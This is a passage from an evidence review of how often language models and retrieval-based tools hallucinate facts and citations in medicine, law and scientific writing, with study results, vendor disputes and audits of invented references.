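| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made successfully | 56 of 64 |
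| Expected treatment points covered, agent | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
| Expected treatment points covered, GPT-4 alone | 30.3% |
| Paragraphs that were correct | 223 of 245 |
| Paragraphs that were wrong but harmless | 16 of 245 |
| Paragraphs that were harmful | 6 of 245 |
| Citations that were correct | 194 of 257 |

The increase from 30.3% to 87.2% is far larger than anything retrieval achieved in the Yale study, mainly because GPT-4 alone lacked information about the patient. It could not measure a tumour or read a slide, and in some cases it responded that it could not solve the problem. The comparison therefore supports the argument that outside sources are most valuable when they supply facts that training data could not contain. It cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the documents, because GPT-4 alone had neither.

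Six of the 245 paragraphs (2.4%) were harmful, but as many as six of the 20 patients could have received harmful advice. About one in four citations was wrong, including 59 that led to sources that did not reflect the model's statement, even though most of the conclusions were right. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Llama 3 70B completed only 39.1% of the required tool calls and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%, often because they supplied the wrong inputs. All three models are now old, and newer ones handle tools much better.

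*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review from August 2026, says the experiment shows technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness. *Precision oncology*, another 2026 review, says the experiment was still the only direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in cancer care.

The case for simpler tools is stronger. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues gave models calculators built for particular clinical scores. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for those based on GPT. The calculators also worked better than retrieval or letting the model write its own code. A formula for kidney function has one right output for a given set of inputs, so the model doesn't need to work it out token by token, though it still has to enter the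 inputs correctly.

### Products that doctors use

Outsiders can seldom inspect how commercial assistants combine these methods. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, retrieves and cites medical literature. UpToDate, a long-established medical reference, now has an AI assistant. In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of the two assistants with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

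General-purpose models outperformed the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate in all three tests. On 500 licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On 500 items from HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. The third test used 100 questions that physicians had asked a general-purpose model at work. Twelve clinicians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. The clinical tools did about as well as Google's automatic search summaries, according to the abstract quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*.

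Both companies objected. Daniel Nadler, a founder of OpenEvidence, told Spichak (2026) in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that the public benchmarks suffered from data contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. UpToDate criticized the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. Contamination is a reasonable concern for the exam questions, but it is unlikely to explain the results of the third round, whose questions came from a working clinic.

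A larger comparison that same summer had the opposite result. In it, 149 practising physicians judged pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, with each physician judging questions in their own specialty. They preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on accuracy, usefulness, completeness, source quality and verifiability. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 to 39 percentage points.

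In each comparison, the real questions came from the same kind of product as the winner. Doctors may ask a search-based tool for evidence and a general chatbot for drafting or explanation, so each set of questions could favour the kind of product it came from. This cannot fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also won when physicians judged answers to 187 HealthBench questions. The judging criteria probably matter too, since two of the five in the larger study concern sources, where a retrieval product should do best. However, the results held when the analysis accounted for whether the judges could see citations.

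Neither comparison isolates the effect of retrieval, because OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 differ in their underlying models, instructions and document collections. A fair test would compare one product with its search on and off, changing nothing else. Because the two comparisons conflict, a hospital choosing between the products has good reason to run a blinded trial on its own doctors' questions before buying either.

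Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers support the claims. The answers averaged 33 references each, far more than a doctor could open between patients. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the service did best on structured questions covered by guidelines and that its accuracy varied in complex cases.

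### Summaries of the patient's own record

Hospitals have also begun to use models on patient records, which the Yale benchmarks could not cover. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarizes patients' notes inside Epic's electronic record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results, which cover 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in seven hospitals.

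The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single facts and labels each fact as hallucinated or not. In 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinated, or about seven per summary. Physicians agreed with the detector's labels on 96.95% of 295 facts, but those came from only five summaries. If the same rate of disagreement held throughout, the true share of hallucinated facts could be between about 9% and 15%. The 11.79% figure also counts a wrong drug allergy the same as a wrong date for a routine visit.

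On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, since hospital notes repeat one another and many are irrelevant to the current admission. But a doctor cannot tell from the summary whether the unused notes contained something important. Kim and colleagues measured this kind of failure as missing evidence, and here the missing fact may not be recorded anywhere else.

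The tool's summaries were also unstable. Two summaries for the same patient had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. Some of that variation may be harmless, because two good summaries can select different details. The variation could also serve as an internal signal, as it does in semantic entropy, by marking facts that appear in only one summary.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the 45.9% as a sign of scepticism. Since roughly one fact in eight was flagged, it could equally mean that too many clinicians trust the tool.

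### From better answers to better care

None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Exam scores measure how well a model answers when someone has already framed the problem and listed the options. Ratings measure whether experts approve of a written answer, and tests on old records measure whether a model can match the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. A model's answer can harm a patient only if the doctor asks the question, believes the answer and acts on it, and the patient does worse as a result.

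An improvement at one step can be lost at the next. Kim and colleagues cite a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning, published in 2024, as evidence that better model output does not necessarily lead to better decisions by the doctors who use it. Their own dermatology test shows that a model can improve on average without missing fewer serious diagnoses. Clinicians reviewed 40 of the records and found an appropriate diagnosis among the smaller model's top three in 85.0% with repaired retrieval and 72.5% without. The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 either way.

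These study designs can support negative conclusions more firmly than positive ones. If a system invents facts about a patient's history, a hospital should fix that without waiting for data on patient outcomes. But a system could pass every test in these studies and still make no difference to patients, or make doctors slower or less careful.

Settling the matter would take a large trial, because serious harm from any one kind of error is uncommon. If 2% of patients had a serious drug reaction and a better assistant cut that to 1.5%, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11,000 patients in each group, compared with the cancer agent's 20 simulated patients. A smaller trial could measure whether prescriptions for patients with poor kidney function follow the current label. This would reflect patient care much more directly than an exam score, though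 correct prescriptions don't guarantee better outcomes.

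## What does the evidence show in law?

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 and other public models on questions about US federal cases that anyone can look up, such as who wrote the opinion or in what year. The models had no legal database to consult. Their hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The models were also poor at predicting their own hallucinations, so their confidence would have been little help to a lawyer deciding which answers to check. They often accepted a user's mistaken assumption about the law.

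For one task, Dahl and colleagues asked a model for a case's central holding, the ruling for which later courts cite it, and compared two of the model's answers. This method is close to the sampling signals that later researchers studied. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may both be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of these answers by hand against the Westlaw database and found only 42 free of hallucination (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

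The same Princeton team measured how much newer models have improved at avoiding hallucinated citations, the crudest kind of error. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 15 citations would average one hallucinated citation. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. These rates are minimums because they exclude real cases cited for something they never decided.

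### Research tools with retrieval

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both launched research assistants with retrieval in late 2023. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested those claims in spring 2024. They registered their 202 queries in advance so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones that produced errors.

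| Kind of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from practice bar exams |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian who blocks a solar panel's sunlight commits theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a named opinion? |

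Members of the team with legal training graded every response by hand. One false statement made a response incorrect, while a partial answer without errors counted as correct. They also checked whether correct responses were grounded, in their strict legal sense of the term. A response was "accurate" if it was both correct and grounded, and "hallucinated" if it was incorrect or misgrounded. It was "incomplete" if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 responses and agreed on 85.4% of them.

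The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 | nearly half |

GPT-4, working closed-book, hallucinated on 43% of the queries. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often, but the last two did so largely by answering fewer queries. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers those two did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Among the answers given, only Lexis+ AI's show a clear benefit. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4, because it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, while the products could decline freely.

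Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers contain more statements that could be false, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. This probably explains part of Westlaw's higher failure rate, but a lawyer still has to check all of a longer answer.

The products list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and estimate what caused the hallucinations. The next table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed, and some hallucinations had several causes.

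| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly from what it had | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose tool often retrieved good documents but misread them. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* had established a rule about collateral for fraudulent loans, but the Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it attributed a defendant's promise to a court. These diagnoses are partly guesswork, since the lists do not show which extracts reached the model.

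The results in the bottom row, for queries with false premises, are encouraging. Dahl and colleagues had found that closed-book models tended to accept false premises, but here Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and even GPT-4 often corrected them. Ask Practical Law AI also seldom hallucinated on these queries, but mostly because it refused to answer them.

### How a real case can mislead

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, with a citation to a real decision. Judge Brinkema wrote that decision, but the tool's summary implied that Judge Ellis did. The decision was also not notable, since it was an unpublished order that only one later case outside the same dispute had cited. The likely cause is embedding search. The order is about 900 words long, uses the word "judge" nine times and concerns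 a plaintiff named William Luther, so its text resembles the query.

A lawyer would discover that mistake on opening the order. The tool's answer about abortion law was harder to catch. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies, Lexis+ AI described it as current law. That standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. The tool did not cite *Casey*, however. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned and that discusses *Casey* at length. LexisNexis's citator even showed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds*, because the symbol describes the cited case and not the rule the tool had taken from it. (The team ran this query as a trial before the study, so the answer is not part of the 17%.)

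This resembles o3's error about *Chevron*, but o3 had no access to the newer ruling, while Lexis+ AI had access to the company's whole collection of case law, including *Dobbs*. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake even though the three articles it cited all discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw's citator marks with a red flag. If so, the overruled rule stays in the answer without the flagged citation, and lawyers have no link to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

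The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should check whether a source has the authority to support a claim, as well as whether the source is real.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study by Magesh and colleagues covered Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. Thomson Reuters objected that the team had tested the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI searches guidance articles by the company's lawyers rather than the case law in Westlaw. The company had refused the team's three requests for access to Westlaw's research tool, but granted it after the first results came out.

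Thomson Reuters' objection is a fair explanation for the 62% of responses that were incomplete, since a tool cannot answer from documents it does not hold. But when the team ran the same queries on Westlaw's tool in May 2024, that tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable.

LexisNexis's defence depended on how it defined "hallucination". With the next version of its tool, the company said that "our promise is not perfection" but that every linked citation would be free of hallucination, meaning that the link leads to a real document. The Wilgarten answer meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet it.

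Another possible objection is that the queries were unusually hard, and the team largely agrees. They wrote the queries to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising claimed, and do not present 17% or 33% as the error rate for lawyers' everyday queries. Nobody outside the companies has a record of what lawyers ask.

The study's most serious limitation is now the age of the products it tested. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, advises reading the study with caution because those versions predate Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel Legal. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted the 17% to 33% range in June 2026 as the hallucination rate for legal research tools with retrieval. Thomson Reuters, however, changed its advertising. Its later marketing for CoCounsel promised to reduce hallucinations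 and included advice to verify everything, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*.

### A randomized trial with law students

These figures all describe what a tool wrote, but a lawyer can correct a draft before anyone else sees it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded finished work. Upper-level law students completed six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as drafting a contract, writing to a client and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and two with no AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine. Tasks were randomly assigned to these three conditions. The published version has 137 students, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for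 Legal Work?*, an article by Clio, the company that now sells Vincent.

The reasoning model and Vincent both significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. The reasoning model deepened the legal analysis. Vincent's advantage was that students who used it introduced no more hallucinations than students who worked without AI.

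The counts behind that last finding are small. The published abstract gives none, but the March 2025 draft reported three hallucinations with Vincent, four with no AI and eleven with o1-preview, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which owned Vincent at the time. The draft had fewer students, so the published totals may differ. If those figures are roughly right, the difference between three and four is not meaningful, and the difference between three and eleven is borderline. A split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if both tools were equally prone to error.

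The trial is still the best evidence that a retrieval tool can speed up legal work without adding invented law, because it has a proper control group and measures what a client would receive. It is weaker evidence about the effect of retrieval itself, because Vincent and o1-preview differ in their underlying models as well as in their access to documents. The students could also remove errors before handing in their work, so the tool could have made many more mistakes than the three that remained. OpenAI and vLex supplied free access but no money; two law firms and the two universities' law schools paid for the study.

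### ChatGPT against specialist products

By 2025 general-purpose chatbots could search the web too. *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI-testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with web search to three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Large US law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Vals AI collected the tools' responses in July 2025, and at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing which tool had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and suitability for a client or colleague 10%.

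ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist legal tools, scoring 80% against their 78% to 81%. The specialist tools scored higher on sources, averaging 76% against ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web while specialist tools often search only their own databases.

ChatGPT was also retrieving documents, so this result isn't evidence for the closed-book approach. It suggests that the public web is often as good as a curated legal database for finding a correct answer, and that the database mainly provides better authority. A lawyer who has to cite something in court may care more about the six-point gap in authority than the tie on accuracy. That gap may be an underestimate, because graders could open ChatGPT's sources more easily. To conceal which product had written each answer, Vals AI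 removed links to proprietary sources but kept links to public ones.

Vals AI also gave the questions to practising lawyers, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. They scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products. The reference answers came with lists of points to cover, and the lawyers lost marks because they wrote shorter replies. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types, mostly where the work required judgement or understanding of context. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

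Several features of the test favour the products. Each question named the body of law to search, which removed a step where Magesh and colleagues saw many failures. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round declined to take part in this one. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. At least one participant is also a customer of Vals AI.

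### Evidence from 2026

The 2026 evidence on the products that most American lawyers use consists mainly of incidents. In April, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that current tools can still produce errors that reach a court, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

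In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built their own systems by combining two search methods with four models, then asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a national civil code in French. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

| Model | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, embedding search | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, embedding search |
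|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

Changing the search method could matter as much as changing the model. GPT-5 did better with keyword search, and GPT-4 with embeddings, on both bodies of law. A law firm therefore cannot assume that a search method that worked well with one model will work well with its successor.

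Individual figures call for some caution. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, which should never exceed the broader rate. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter rate is 16.6%, twice the broader 8.3%, presumably because the two rates rest on different comparisons. On a separate set of 142 questions written by hand, queries with a false premise produced many hallucinations, so the good performance that Magesh and colleagues found on such queries does not hold for every system.

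Using a small, relevant collection of documents does not guarantee reliable answers either. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defence lawyers loaded relevant briefs into NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, and gave it 100 queries. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including false citations, incomplete answers and a failure to deal with legal nuance. Because these problems include more than hallucinations, the 66% is not comparable with Magesh and colleagues' rates.

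Demir studied what a model does when a search fails to find the right case. The test uses 5,314 passages from American opinions, each citing a case, and asks which of five holdings belongs to the cited case. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six generative models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do this less often. Lack of legal knowledge was not the main problem, since the best of the six picked the right holding about three times in four when shown only the citation, compared with one in five for guessing.

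The same experiment gives more encouraging evidence for internal signals than Dahl and colleagues' did. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Their probability for "none of these" separated items missing the right holding from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. However, choosing from a fixed list is much easier than answering an open question, and the most cautious model also rejected many correct holdings. That model, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items missing the right one, but it also declined 26% of the items that included it.

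A decision model was more useful as a second opinion. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one additional unnecessary check for each wrong holding avoided.

### Invented authorities in court

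In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," the judge wrote. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) calls made-up cases the best-known kind of AI mistake in law. Penalties have grown since *Mata*. Clio puts sanctions for AI misuse in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000, of which one Oregon lawyer reportedly accounted for $109,700.

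Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases and lists invented authorities separately from misdescribed ones. By Demir's count, 933 of its 2,203 cases in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. The two kinds of error often occur together, and misdescriptions can remain after the inventions are corrected. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained of invented quotations in a brief. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a new version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

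Software can find many of these errors, but it also raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, then added the 300 hand-checked answers from Dahl and colleagues. Their best checker, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the bad citations. It caught 83.2% of misdescribed holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find outside subscription databases. Its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in real filings, where bad citations are much rarer than in this test.

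*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. But the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and the last quarter had reached 117 by that November date, a pace of about 200 for the full three months. Charlotin credits better models and tools for the fall. Some of it may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions, since the database depends on referrals and searches.

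These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. The 2,334 bad filings would be about 12% of the total if there were 20,000, but only about 0.01% if there were 20 million. Charlotin leans towards the view that they are rare, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The numerator is incomplete too. The database covers court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court, according to its scope note, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. A false citation enters the count only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. A distorted holding from a real case is easier to miss than an invented case, which a search would fail to find, so the database probably understates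 the kind of error that remains when models use retrieval. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are more accessible.

The database is also weak evidence for choosing between tools. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who seldom have access to commercial legal databases, and some entries record the use of AI only as "implied". If few cases name Lexis or Westlaw, the reason could be that those products make fewer errors, their users check more carefully, or fewer people use them to draft court papers.

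## What does the evidence show in science?

Scientists use language models to find what other researchers have reported, to write papers with reference lists and, increasingly, to calculate and prove things. A search can supply those findings, a bibliographic database can confirm that a cited paper exists, and a proof checker can test a mathematical claim.

### Questions about the literature

OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), answers questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. It takes the 100 closest passages from the collection, adds papers from a keyword search and a web search, and reranks them all, keeping at most three passages from any one paper. A model then drafts an answer with numbered citations, writes up to three comments on the draft, such as a request for results from other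 kinds of task, and revises it to address each one. If a comment points to missing material, the model also writes a query for another search. Finally, it looks for claims that still need a source and adds citations from the retrieved passages. Wallat and colleagues call this practice of attaching sources to existing text unfaithful by design.

PaperQA2, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, gives a model tools for searching by keyword, following citations to and from a useful paper, gathering evidence and writing the answer, and lets it choose the order in which to use them (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*). To gather evidence, a model reads each promising passage, summarizes what is relevant to the question and scores its relevance. Only the best summaries go into the prompt for the final answer. If they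 seem insufficient, the model can search again with other keywords.

Asai and colleagues compared both systems with closed-book models on 100 computer science questions. Experts listed the points a good answer should contain, and an OpenAI model scored each answer out of 100. The citation score combines citation precision and recall.

| System | Answer score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 41.9 | 0.0 |
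| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar with a specially trained Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |

Plain retrieval raised GPT-4o's answer score by seven points here, but hardly changed its results on the medical benchmarks in the Yale study. This is probably because the questions here are about what papers report, so the right passages contain the answer. The scoring also favours retrieval a little, because 40% of the answer score depends on general qualities, including length and citations. PaperQA2 may have been at a disadvantage because Asai and colleagues could not give it paywalled papers.

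The closed-book models scored almost nothing for citations because most of the papers they cited do not exist. GPT-4o invented 79% of its references in computer science and 95% in biomedicine, while Llama 3.1 8B invented 92% and 98%. OpenScholar's small model invented none, largely because the system takes its citations from retrieved passages. It still scored 47.9 for citations, because many of its claims lacked good support. Asai and colleagues think the measure may be too strict, because a citation in a neighbouring sentence sometimes supports a claim.

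Reranking passages improved citation quality more than having the model criticize its own drafts. Removing reranking lowered the small model's citation score to 28.2, while removing self-criticism raised it slightly, to 50.2. GPT-4o did benefit from self-criticism, but its score fell further without reranking (to 22.9) than without self-criticism (to 31.0).

Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with ones written by experts, who had spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the expert 70% of the time and the small version 51% of the time, but closed-book GPT-4o only 32% of the time. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts', which could have swayed the scientists. But when the team cut 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to roughly the experts' length, the scientists still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the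 time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. The scientists spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, so they can't have checked many of the sources.

Skarlinski and colleagues tested accuracy more directly, with 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The human experts, who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science, had about a week to answer a share of the questions with any online tools they liked. The experts' figure in the first column is calculated from their figures in the other two.

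| | Questions answered | Right, among those answered | Right, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 78% | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Experts | about 92% | 73.8% | 67.7% |

PaperQA2 and the experts found about the same number of right answers, though the paper's title calls PaperQA2's performance superhuman. PaperQA2's advantage was that it declined to answer more often, which gave it a selective risk of 15%, compared with 26% for the experts. The experts earned a bonus for getting as many questions right as possible, so they may have had the same incentive to guess as the models Kalai and colleagues describe.

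The team also used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts compared statements from these articles with statements from the matching human-written Wikipedia articles, without knowing which were which. They found that the citation failed to support 13.5% of the PaperQA2 statements and 24.9% of the Wikipedia statements.

Both systems used models from 2024. *Nature* published a later version of the OpenScholar study in February 2026, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a successor, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps. In the cardiology study by Shin and colleagues, newer models with search rarely invented papers but still made other citation errors. The agents in *ScholarCatalyst* missed many relevant papers.

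### References to papers that do not exist

Many authors use models without these safeguards, and some invented references reach print. Auditors count them with software that extracts each reference from a paper, searches for its title in bibliographic databases and flags any title without a close match. Most flags are false alarms, because the databases have gaps and the software garbles some titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, confirmed only 30 of 464 flagged references as invented.

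*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how inaccurate such a count can be. In January, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. In November, İlter revised that figure to 0.14%, or 13 invented references out of 9,012. The first audit had extracted references from PDF files, which damaged many identifiers, and had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had counted as "phantoms" was invented.

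Larger audits also find that invented references are rare, but they show a steep rise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many references had no match before ChatGPT and counted only the later excess as invented, which largely cancels out the matching software's usual errors. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, looked for individual invented references in biomedical papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did the same for papers from three language technology conferences and checked every flagged paper by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines invented references that the company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

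| Audit | Papers examined | Invented references found | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million preprints and journal papers | About 147,000 in 2025, projected from data to August | Inventions that use a real title |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers | In one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 | References without a PubMed number |
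| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers | In 20 papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025 | References that mention neither these conferences nor arXiv |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025 | 100, in 53 papers | Anything GPTZero's tool did not flag |

The two largest audits give very different rates of invented references. For PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in August 2025 were invented. The figures in the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues work out at about 0.013% for the end of that year, roughly a twentieth of that rate. The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit examined only references with a PubMed number. An invented paper has no such number unless someone makes one up or borrows one, so this filter may have removed most invented references before the search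 began. The *Lancet* audit is therefore better evidence of the trend than of how common invented references are.

Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references among many real ones, which makes them hard to notice. But CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique in which 60% of the 30 references checked were invented. All the invented references were tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists.

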